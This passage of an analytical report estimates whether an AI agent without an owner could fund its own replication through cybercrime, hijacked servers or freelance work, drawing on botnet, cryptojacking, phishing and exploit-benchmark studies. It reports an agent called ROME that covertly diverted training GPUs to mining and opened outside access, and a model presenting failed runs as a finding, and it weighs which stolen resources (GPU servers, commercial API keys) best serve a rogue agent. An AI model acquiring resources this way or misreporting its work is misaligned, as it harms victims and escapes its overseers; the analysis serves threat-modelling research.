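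The statistical result is strong, but it doesn't show that the programs fought. Most of the effect came from two kinds of attack on Windows computers. Blaster used one of them and made computers restart, often several times a day. Crandall and colleagues suggest that botnet operators repaired the flaw Blaster used so that their own machines would run more smoothly, which would be competition in the ordinary sense. But they also suggest that annoyed administrators may have secured whole networks against both kinds of attack, in which case Blaster harmed its rivals indirectly.

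They conclude that these programs were competing for the patience of the people in charge of the computers. This matters for an AI agent because running a model makes a cheap device hot and slow, so its owner might unplug it. A botnet operator who needs only the device's internet connection would then lose that connection, and so would have a reason to remove the agent even though the two use different resources.

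### Sharing a machine

Fighting shows that criminals value some machines, but not that they have taken every vulnerable machine or that each machine has room for only one occupant. Hilt and colleagues say nothing technical prevents a router from holding several botnet programs at once. Operators remove their rivals because they don't want to share the bandwidth.

Kimwolf is the clearest recent example of sharing. Many of the TV boxes it infected came with residential proxy software already installed, or required the buyer to install it. A flaw in a large proxy network called IPIDEA let Kimwolf's operators reach the boxes through that software, and Synthient found that new Kimwolf infections matched addresses that IPIDEA was offering for rent. Ecologists call it facilitation when one occupant makes it easier for another to move in, as the proxy software did here. Crandall and colleagues looked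 for this effect and didn't find it.

Kimwolf's operators also had reason to leave the proxy software in place, because they could use it to get back in. After one attempt to take down their control servers, they rebuilt the botnet from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. IPIDEA says it has since fixed the flaw, and Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, thinks the fix worked.

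The speed of that recovery also shows that two million devices were still open to anyone who knew how to get in. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the flaw had been in use for months but that only a handful of criminal groups seemed to know about it. Most other criminals had left the boxes alone because they didn't know how to reach them, rather than because the boxes earned too little or had vigilant owners.

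Mirai's doubling in November 2016 had a similar cause, and so did the growth of Hajime, a botnet that targeted many of the same devices. Hajime peaked at more than 95,000 active devices after its operators added new ways to break into them, according to the University of Maryland. An agent good at finding unknown flaws could therefore gain access to many machines without displacing anyone. It would have them to itself only until other criminals, who can also use AI to look for flaws, found the same ones.

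### Few measurements of vacancy

Nobody seems to have measured what share of vulnerable devices is unoccupied at a given time, or what share holds more than one malicious program. To find out, researchers would usually have to access the devices, which is illegal in most countries without the owners' permission.

Counting exposed devices from outside is a poor way to tell how many are occupied. Mirai shut off many of the services that an internet scan looks for, so an occupied device could disappear from the scan while an empty one remained. Many exposed devices were also not vulnerable, at least to Mirai. Before the outbreak, China had 22.5% of the devices that accepted the type of remote login Mirai used, but later only 6.5% of the infections. Colombia had 1.7% of those devices and 14% of the infections.

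The figures for TV boxes are just as easy to misread. IPIDEA advertised more than 100 million home connections, and Synthient found that over two-thirds of the exposed devices in IPIDEA's pool were Android devices that anyone could take over without a password. These figures can't be multiplied to get an estimate of about 67 million open devices, because the two-thirds applies only to exposed devices and the 100 million is a seller's claim about connections.

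Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that criminals still widely exploit factory passwords almost ten years after Mirai, so manufacturers and owners have not eliminated the supply of vulnerable devices. But because the exploitation is so widespread, criminals probably already occupy many of those devices.

The evidence on sharing is a little more useful for judging an agent's chances, because it shows which parts of a machine the existing occupants leave unused. Flooding attacks and proxies mainly use a device's internet connection, so even a TV box that holds both Kimwolf and proxy software may have most of its processor time free, though that time is worth very little. Servers have far more computing power, but miners already compete for it. Hijacked servers with idle GPUs would be better than either, but there is no public count of them.

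## What does cybercrime pay a newcomer?

In most kinds of cybercrime, the average newcomer earns very little, so an AI agent that has to pay for its model might not be able to support itself by copying criminals. Criminals' earnings also indicate how hard they would compete with an agent for machines, because they hold on to machines to make money from them.

### Mining on other people's machines

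Cryptojackers don't need customers or gullible victims. They earn new coins by running programs that do the repetitive calculations needed to keep a cryptocurrency's records secure. Most miners join a pool, which divides the coins among its members in proportion to the work each has done.

Many mining pools publish what they have paid into each member's wallet. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, used these records to measure criminals' income. They examined about 4.5 million suspicious files from 2007 to 2019, extracted the wallet addresses from those that mined, and grouped files that shared a wallet or a server into campaigns. They found that pools had paid 2,235 Monero-mining campaigns a total of about 741,000 coins, which was over 4% of all the Monero in circulation and worth about $58 million when paid out.

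A few campaigns took most of this. One received $20 million, and the top ten mined more coins than the other 2,225 combined. About 90% of the campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each, worth less than $7,800 at the average value per coin across all payments. The true total was higher, because the researchers found almost 5,000 criminal accounts at a popular pool that didn't publish its payments.

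Some of the differences in earnings came from luck. One campaign mined 42,000 coins worth $323,000, while another mined about half as many and received $5 million because it was paid when the price was high. Earnings also depended on upkeep, because Monero changed its mining method three times between April 2018 and March 2019 and operators had to update their programs each time. Only 28% of the campaigns were still active after the first change and 3.5% after the third. Some had probably ended earlier for other reasons, but Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil think the changes stopped most of them. An AI agent could easily make such updates, which would give it an advantage over careless operators but not over the ten that made most of the money.

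Monero now issues 432 new coins a day, shared among all its miners, and adding miners does not increase that number. At an assumed price of $300 a coin, that is about $130,000 a day. If criminals still mined 4.4% of the coins, all cryptojacking of Monero would bring in about $5,700 a day. The agent in the earlier example needed $25 a day to pay its costs and replace itself, so all of this income would support about 230 copies.

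A server that did three millionths of the network's work would earn about 39 cents a day at that price. Electricity prices offer a rough check on this figure. Legal miners add machines while mining pays more than it costs and switch them off when it doesn't, so a machine's income tends to stay near its running cost. A cryptojacker's profit is therefore roughly what the victim pays for the electricity. A server that draws 300 watts uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost 36 cents at 5 cents each and 72 cents at 10 cents.

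### Spam and the price of an infected computer

A botnet can also send advertising. For *Spamalytics* (2008), researchers infiltrated a botnet called Storm and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to harmless imitations of the advertised sites. Over 19 days, 347.6 million messages for an online pharmacy led 28 people to try to buy something, or one person for every 12.4 million messages. Their orders would have totaled $2,732, less than $8 per million messages.

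Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million messages at the time, so a newcomer who hired one would have lost about nine-tenths of the fee. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, and estimated its sales across the whole botnet at about $7,000 a day. The pharmacy probably kept half of that.

The 31,348 machines that sent these messages brought in less than nine cents of sales each. They may have sent other spam that the researchers didn't see, because most connected to the researchers' servers only once and the average connection lasted 40 minutes. Nine cents per 40 minutes would be about $3 a day, but only if mail providers kept accepting the messages. Of the machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Those that were blacklisted after they started sending were typically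 added within an hour and a half.

Spam and spam filters have both changed since 2008, so these rates are a poor guide to what an agent would earn now. They do show how little a message must cost for spam to be profitable. If an agent spends 200 tokens on a personal message and pays 50 cents per million tokens, a million messages cost $100 to write. On average, each message would have to earn almost 13 times as much as one of Storm's just to cover that cost.

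Criminals can buy infections instead of breaking into computers themselves. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four services that install customers' programs on other people's computers. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular ones, mostly in Asia. The operators of 12 of the 20 most common malware families at the time bought infections this way. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, a later study published by Google, reports higher prices for unwanted but less clearly criminal software, at $100 to $1,500 per thousand installations.

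These prices suggest that buyers expected to earn little from each computer. Someone who pays 18 cents for a computer and keeps it for a month needs to make only 0.6 cents a day to recover the price. One reason a computer is worth so little is that the seller may put several customers' programs on it. Caballero and colleagues point out that each additional program makes the owner more likely to notice and clean the machine.

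An agent that is good at capturing ordinary computers would therefore be offering something that criminals could buy for under 20 cents a machine. Its skill would be worth more for capturing computers that the services don't sell, such as well-protected servers.

### Crime as an overfished sea

A crime that anyone can take up should pay little if the supply of victims' money is limited. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) makes this argument about phishing, in which criminals trick people into typing their passwords into fake websites. It compares phishers to fishermen who share a sea that nobody owns. Each fisherman keeps what he catches but leaves fewer fish for everyone else.

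In their model, X is the pool of money that phishers could steal, E is their total effort and H is their total take per unit of time. The pool changes at the rate

dX/dt = f(X) − mH

where f(X) is how fast the pool regrows. The factor m is at least 1, because a victim who loses one dollar may also become more careful with the rest. Phishers can keep up a steady take only if it matches the regrowth, so H = f(X)/m. More effort means a smaller pool. The steady take therefore rises with effort at first, reaches a peak and then falls.

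An hour of phishing has a cost, *a*, which includes what the phisher could have earned elsewhere. Newcomers keep arriving as long as the average take per hour, *H/E*, is above *a*. They stop when it falls to *a*, at which point the average phisher does no better than he would in other work.

Suppose the steady take is E × (40 − 0.02E) dollars a day, where E is the total number of hours everyone works. The take peaks at $20,000 a day, when E is 1,000.

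| Who can phish | Cost per hour | Hours worked per day | Total take per day | Total profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gang that keeps everyone else out | $10 | 750 | $18,750 | $11,250 |
| Anyone | $10 | 1,500 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Anyone, after automation | $2 | 1,900 | $3,800 | $0 |

In this example, automation cuts the cost of phishing to a fifth, and the total take falls by three-quarters. The first phisher to automate makes a profit because he still takes in $10 an hour but now spends only $2. That profit disappears once others have the same tools. "Low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs," Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*.

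This is the break-even rule from ecology, with money in place of free machines. An AI agent has no other job to give up, so it might undercut human phishers easily. But a criminal who directs the same model has the same token costs, and he doesn't have to earn enough to replace copies that defenders remove. He does have to spend time supervising, but one person can supervise many agents.

Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing could have reached this balance even though it is new and illegal, because it only takes enough newcomers to compete away the profit, and this can happen quickly even in dangerous trades. For example, English privateers who robbed Spanish and French ships in the 1620s lost their unusually high profits within four years.

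Another objection is that nobody would keep phishing if it paid so badly. One answer is that people gamble on a big win and believe stories of easy money, and that experienced phishers may earn more by selling tools to these beginners than by phishing. If enough people work at a loss, the average return falls below what the work costs. A population of replicators that has to live on its earnings would then die out, while human beginners would keep arriving.

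Herley and Florêncio's argument is convincing about the average newcomer, but their estimate of total phishing losses is weaker. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million American internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of those lost money, and that each lost $200. This gives $61 million a year, or about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that another study had counted in one underground market. The $200 was the median loss in a survey, and using the survey's mean of $886 would raise the total to about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the mean because a few people who exaggerate can inflate it, but if a few victims really do lose large sums, an estimate based on the median leaves out most of the money.

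### What the losses reported to the FBI show

Losses reported to the FBI have since grown enormously, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The money was not in the crimes that are easiest to commit, so this growth need not contradict the idea of an overfished sea.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 191,561 complaints about phishing and related impersonation in 2025, more than for any other category. Phishing was not among the ten crimes with the largest total losses, and the tenth of those cost victims $282 million, so the average loss per phishing complaint was below $1,500. Investment scams brought 72,984 complaints and losses of $8.6 billion, or about $118,000 per complaint. These scams often require weeks of conversation with each victim, which limits how many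 people one criminal can deceive.

This pattern fits the theory, but it isn't a clean test, because phishing is often the first step in another crime and the FBI may record the loss under that crime. Agents can also hold long conversations cheaply, which might make it practical to commit crimes that are too laborious for people. However, this would help human-run gangs as well.

Losses are also larger than criminals' income. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in 2025 an FBI team handled 3,900 cases in which criminals tried to steal a total of $1.16 billion. The team froze $679 million, so the criminals could have kept at most $481 million, before paying the people who moved the money for them. Ransomware also causes downtime and repair costs, which can be large but earn the attacker nothing. Many victims left these costs out of their reported ransomware losses, which totaled only $32.3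 million.

Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans actually lost $148 billion, seven times the reported figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Even if that estimate is right, we can't work out a newcomer's income from it, because nobody knows how many criminals share the money or how evenly.

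Research suggests that most cybercriminals are poorly paid. Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre studied posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that much of the work was tedious maintenance, such as keeping customers happy and dealing with bans from hosting companies. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), they call this work "aspirational" and compare the workers to low-level drug dealers who live with their parents. An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012) describes cybercrime as "a relentless, low-profit struggle for the majority".

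Forum posts probably overrepresent beginners, since successful criminals have less reason to discuss their work there. But a newly launched agent would be a beginner too. It could do much of this routine work well, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* argues that criminals now depend on such work because they rent tools and services from one another. An agent might therefore earn money as a criminal's system administrator. It would first need an employer who trusted it and preferred paying it to running their own agent.

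### Searching for flaws in smart contracts

Finding software flaws takes more skill than sending spam. Researchers have directly compared an agent's costs with what it could steal from one kind of software, smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that automatically holds and moves money on a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency. Anyone can read many of these programs, and a mistake in one may let a stranger empty it.

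In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from research programmes connected with Anthropic, reported testing AI agents on simulated copies of such contracts. The most informative test used 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in all.

| GPT-5's search | Amount |
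|---|---|
| Cost of examining one contract | $1.22 |
| Cost of examining all 2,849 | $3,476 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Revenue per flaw found | $1,847 |
| Profit per flaw found | $109 |

The $218 profit shows that such a search can pay for its model use, but it came from only two finds. If flaws of the same value turned up at random, finding two would be consistent with an average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per search, or about $450 to $13,300 in revenue.

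An agent that could afford to examine 1,425 contracts would find one flaw on average, but it would have a 37% chance of finding none. This risk is another reason for copies to pool their money.

The search is also hard to repeat, because the contracts had accumulated over six months. About 16 new ones appeared each day, so the flaws were worth roughly $20 a day in revenue, less than the $25 that a single copy needed in the earlier example. Agents that watched constantly might have earned more. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October but could have yielded almost $19,000 in June. Catching it then would have raised average revenue to about $110 a day, enough for four copies. The real figure could be higher still, because the sample left out other blockchains and may have missed contracts that thieves had already emptied.

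Other people were looking for the same flaws. A well-meaning stranger rescued the money at risk from the first flaw, and a real attacker used the second to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it. Developers could also run the same search before they release a contract. This would cost $1.22 per contract, while a thief has to examine about 1,400 contracts for each flaw he finds. But many developers of small contracts don't check them, and the researchers couldn't reach the developers of either vulnerable contract.

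Agents have since become much better at this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 flaws that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Simulated revenue doubled every 0.7 months across releases since Claude Opus 4.5.

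These results are not directly comparable with the $218 profit. The researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable, so the agents spent nothing on searching through thousands of secure ones. In the 2025 tests on flaws that attackers had already exploited, two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so a few rich targets can dominate such a total. The agents in Cheng and colleagues' simulation also had no competitors, whereas real attackers had already emptied all 12 contracts.

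Costs have probably fallen as well. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% across four generations of Claude, so the same budget bought 3.4 times as many exploits. If the cost of the whole search fell as much, each flaw would cost about $510 to find, and the profit would rise from $109 to more than $1,300. Early agents could profit well from such cheap searches for a while, but once many others searched too, only the first to reach each flaw would make money from it.

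### The agent that mined during its training

One AI agent began mining cryptocurrency although nobody had asked it to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba trained the agent, called ROME, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining.

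The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times, while the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused them. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and had once opened a connection that could have let an outsider reach the server. Neither was part of its task. The researchers called these actions side effects of learning to use tools. They then created training examples of safe behaviour and placed tighter restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

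The incident is good evidence that an agent can start mining without being told to, but much weaker evidence that the agent was trying to support itself financially. The team doesn't report how much ROME mined, who would have received the coins or whether ROME tried to spend any. It may have repeated commands from its training data without any plan for the money.

Mining was also a poor use of the hardware. A data-centre GPU such as the H200 rents for about $110 a day. At 700 watts, it uses less than $2 of electricity a day, and mining would tend to earn roughly that much in the long run. ROME could mine only because Alibaba was paying for the chips.

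### What is one hijacked server worth?

An agent would want a hijacked server for its own model, while a criminal might mine on it or rent out its internet connection. For an agent, the machine's value per day is

tokens generated per day × value of a token

where the value of a token is the lower of two amounts: what the agent would pay a provider for it, and what the agent can earn with it after other costs. A token that earns a lot is still worth no more than its price if the agent can simply buy another.

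The table compares an ordinary server with one that also has a 24-gigabyte GPU. All the inputs are assumptions. Mining brings in 40 cents a day on the processor and another 60 cents on the GPU, which is about what the electricity costs. The proxy carries 10 gigabytes a day at 5 cents per gigabyte, a low price because websites are more likely to flag traffic from servers as suspicious than traffic from home connections. The model generates 20 tokens a second on the ordinary server and 100 on the GPU, and a provider would charge 50 cents per million tokens.

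| Use | Ordinary server, per day | Server with a GPU, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Proxy rental | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Running a model that is busy 10% of the time | $0.09 | $0.43 |
| Running a model that is always busy | $0.86 | $4.32 |

Either a miner or an agent could also rent out the machine's internet connection, so the comparison is between using the processor to mine and using it to run a model. On the ordinary server, the machine is worth more to the agent than to a miner only if the agent's model is busy at least 46% of the time. With a GPU, the threshold is 23%.

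A lone agent may fall short of both figures, because its model is often idle. Several copies could keep one GPU busy by taking turns, and they would gain even more by sending their requests at the same time. If eight copies together got 400 tokens a second from the GPU, it would save them about $17 a day, many times what a miner would earn.

Household devices are worth more to the criminals who already have them than to a newcomer. Renting computing power equal to a TV box's costs less than seven cents a month, or about 0.2 cents a day. If the box carries one gigabyte of proxy traffic a day at 10 cents a gigabyte, its internet connection is worth more than 40 times as much as its processor.

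The comparison also changes with the price of coins. If a boom raised earnings from GPU mining to $4 a day, a miner would value the GPU server slightly more than a lone agent running its model nonstop would. A cryptojacker already on the server could also switch from mining to selling access to a model if he realised that the GPU was worth more that way. He would have to find customers and might have to cut his price to attract them, whereas an agent can use the model's tokens itself.

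That advantage depends on the agent having profitable work. Even an agent that kept the GPU busy all day would make more money by using it for mining if its work earned less than about 12 cents per million tokens.

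## How much paid online work is open to an agent without an owner?

An agent could also cover its costs with lawful work, such as designing logos or writing reports for clients it deals with only online. It would have to produce work that clients accept and charge more than the work costs, while competing with people and companies that can use the same models. Without an owner, it also can't sign contracts or receive money in an owner's name, which lowers both what it can charge and how much it keeps.

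### What clients would accept

The best evidence on the quality of such work comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D models, animations, floor plans, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project paid $200 and took 11.5 hours. The averages were much higher, at $632.60 and 28.9 hours, because some projects were very large.

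An agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Almost half of the failures looked amateurish, and more than a third were incomplete, such as videos that ended early. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports. Scale AI, which developed the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, concluded that agents were good at creating something from a simple prompt but bad at complex editing and at following a precise brief with many steps.

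Scores have since risen quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last two columns of the table show the most an agent could spend on each attempt without losing money if it took every project, succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive ones, and was paid only for work that passed.

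| Agent | Projects passed | Break-even spending at $200 a project | Break-even spending at $632.60 a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | $8 | $26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $13 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 |

The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, a limit set high enough for most attempts to finish below it. But to break even at the median price, the agent would have had to spend less than $32 per project on average. Better models also account for only part of the improvement. The first agents had a limit of $30 per project and a simpler harness, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, a full set of professional design programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. An agent with less to spend might do worse.

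An agent could do better by choosing its projects. Agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people many hours as on short ones, so an agent should prefer large, well-paid jobs in the fields it is good at. But it would also need to recognise when its work was good enough to deliver, and current models are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and compared the agent's version with the human one as a client would. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators approved 6.25%. Even if the judge never rejected good work, about two-thirds of what it approved was unacceptable. An owner can catch some of these failures before the client sees them, but an agent working alone would deliver them.

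The index could understate what agents can earn, because a client who would pay a professional $200 might pay $20 for something rougher. But it also leaves out parts of a freelancer's work, since it excludes projects that need direct contact with the client and the agents never had to find a client or agree on a price. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two others are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

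### What an employer would accept

*We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) tested models on the regular work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, which requires gathering context and using judgement. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a human employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%, but all of their work would have needed revision. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

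Three weeks later, newer models had narrowed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. That result is more relevant to a freelance agent, since many clients expect less from a contractor than from an employee. A research group probably also has higher standards than a client who wants a cheap logo.

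Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step themselves. A client who can get an acceptable chart directly from a model has little reason to pay an unknown agent for one.

### More music and code than anyone uses

AI has made music almost free to produce, but AI-generated tracks get little genuine listening on the streaming service Deezer. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically fake listening set up to collect royalties, and it doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fake. If 85% are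 fake, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to AI music. Uploads are all new, whereas streams cover the whole catalogue, and most new songs by unknown human musicians probably attract few listeners too. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. It has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells its detection technology to other companies. But poor quality doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test, yet 45% of streaming users wanted to filter AI music out. Deezer plans to let users hide AI songs from their searches completely before the end of 2026. A musician agent would therefore struggle to find an audience even if its songs were as good as anyone's.

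Software shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with their use of AI tools. The tools raised the number of changes developers made to their code by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Across four app marketplaces, the paper found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage, so the average app had fewer users.

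They explain this by human bottlenecks: people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a 10% fall in the relative cost of AI raises its use relative to human effort by only about 2.5%. The standard production formula with that elasticity is

releases = [a × C^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

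where C is the amount of coding and H the amount of human effort, each set to 1 before AI, and a is the weight of coding. If H stays at 1, a weight of 0.57 reproduces the measured results, since raising C to 2.8 raises releases to 1.3. With the same weight, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only about a third.

An agent that sold only code would therefore be selling something already in surplus. One that could also do the rest of the work would avoid the bottleneck, but it would still have to find users in marketplaces where total usage hasn't grown.

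Some open-source projects report a rise in low-quality AI submissions that waste their developers' time, according to Scientific American. Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, are exposed to the same problem because a model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose a developer who costs $60 an hour needs half an hour to check each report. If one report in fifty describes a real flaw, the checking costs $1,500 for every flaw found, on top of the reward. To avoid that cost, an organiser could charge a deposit, accept reports only from people with a good record, or end the scheme. Each of these would shut out an unknown agent, even if its reports were accurate.

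### The entry argument

These markets illustrate a general reason to doubt that an agent could support itself through paid work. If anyone can hire the same model, the price of a task should fall towards the cost of the tokens it uses. Suppose a report sells for $200 and a model can write it for $16. New sellers will keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the tokens and the seller's own time. In Herley and Florêncio's model, phishers compete away their profits in the same way.

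Prices have a long way to fall. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned an average of about $22 an hour, while the newsletter Latent Space estimates that GPT-6 Astra does an engineer's work for under $6 an hour. The Latent Space figure comes from enthusiastic early testers and covers only one profession, so the true gap may be smaller. But Epoch AI finds that the price of AI is falling by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, the report's $16 worth of tokens would cost about $1.20 a year later, and competitors would push the report's price down accordingly. The computing power now under construction could also support more agents than the United States has workers, according to Epoch AI, and nearly all of those agents would presumably have owners.

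Some tasks already pay too little to justify using the best models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. An agent could do these tasks with a cheaper model, but so could anyone else.

Prices don't always fall to cost. A client may stay with a designer who has delivered before, or pay extra for someone to hold responsible if the work goes wrong. These exceptions mostly protect sellers with a known identity and a track record, so they help an established freelancer who secretly uses a model far more than an agent with a new account.

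Rapid progress in AI offers an agent without an owner a better opportunity. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, so models keep learning to do jobs that still sell at human prices. The first sellers to notice that a model can do a job can earn a large margin for a while. An ownerless agent that searched for such jobs around the clock might often be among the first, but owners can have their agents do the same.

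### The cost of having no identity

An agent without an owner would have more trouble getting paid than its competitors. It isn't a legal person, so it can't sign an enforceable contract or sue a client who keeps the work and refuses to pay. Marketplaces and banks commonly ask for proof of identity, and models from early 2025 failed every identity check in the AI Security Institute's tests. Better forgeries may pass, but a platform that detects one later can close the account and keep the balance. The agent could instead accept cryptocurrency, which many clients don't use, or give a person a share to receive its money, but that person could easily take everything.

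Reputation is a particular problem for an agent that replicates. A copy inherits its parent's skills and instructions but not its good reviews, which belong to an account. If each copy opens its own account, it starts as an unknown seller and probably has to work cheaply for its first clients. If all the copies share one account, they share its reviews, but a single complaint or identity check can end the income of all of them. The large amount of AI work on offer probably also makes reviews more important, because a polished sample no longer shows that the seller is competent.

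These costs together form the identity handicap:

margin = price − running cost − identity handicap

In a hypothetical example, an agent without an owner sells reports, and each attempt at one uses one million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes prices for Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an attempt costs $12. If clients accept three attempts in four and pay nothing for the rest, the running cost is $16 per paid report. The agent is also assumed to lose 20% of each report's price to middlemen, frozen accounts and unpaid bills, and to spend $3 per report on replacing accounts. It competes with an owner who needs $4 per report to make supervising the work worthwhile.

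| Price of the report | Identity handicap | Margin of the agent without an owner | Owner's profit after $4 for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $23 | $61 | $80 |
| $40 | $11 | $13 | $20 |
| $20 | $7 | −$3 | $0 |

At $100, both the owners and the agent do well, which attracts more sellers. Owners keep entering until the price falls to $20, but the agent starts losing money below $23.75. Its handicap hardly matters while prices are high, but becomes decisive as competition lowers them.

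### An agent that owes nobody a profit

The obvious reply is that an agent without an owner has no one to pay. It doesn't need a salary or a return for investors, so it could accept jobs that an owner would refuse. This is a real advantage, and the example shows how large it is. Once competition has set the price at the running cost plus what the owner needs, the agent's margin is

margin = owner's required return − identity handicap

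In the example, this is $4 − $7 = −$3. The agent can survive only where an owner would spend more on supervising the work than the agent loses by having no identity.

That is unlikely for common tasks, because the cost of supervision per task falls with scale. An owner who values his time at $30 an hour and spends an hour a day supervising agents needs $3 per report if they finish ten reports a day, but only three cents if they finish a thousand. Small, unusual jobs are more promising, since each may need separate instructions from the owner. If an owner needs $10 to make such a job worthwhile, competition stops lowering the price at $26. The agent's handicap is then $8.20, which leaves it $1.80 per job.

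A replicating population, however, needs some profit to replace the copies it loses. In the earlier example, this took a surplus of $5 a day per copy, or $1 per job for an agent that completed five jobs a day. The unusual jobs would cover that with 80 cents per job to spare. If replacing accounts cost $4 per job instead of $3, the population would shrink. Such unusual jobs may well exist, but the population would have to keep finding them without help and would have little room for mistakes.

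Stolen computing power changes the calculation more. If the agent paid nothing for its tokens, its margin on a $20 report would rise from −$3 to $13, but only if it had stolen access to the kind of model the report requires. The open-weight models that fit on a hijacked gaming computer are cheap to use legally. At 50 cents per million tokens, an attempt of the same length costs 55 cents, so hijacking the computer saves less than a dollar per report, far less than the handicap.

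A stolen key to a leading commercial model is therefore worth much more to a working agent than a stolen computer, until someone notices the charges. But a criminal with the same key could use his own agent to work on the same reports, and he may already have a bank account to receive the money.

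## Have any AI agents lived on their own earnings?

No public record shows an AI agent paying all its own costs with money from customers. Since early 2025, people have had agents run shops and radio stations, look for freelance work and launch cryptocurrencies. Some of these agents made sales, and one built up a large balance, but in every case someone else supplied part of what the agent needed.

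### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has AI agents run businesses, began with a simulated vending machine, *Vending-Bench* (2025), which tests whether a model can keep making sensible decisions over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each task is simple, but the agents often performed worse as a run went on.

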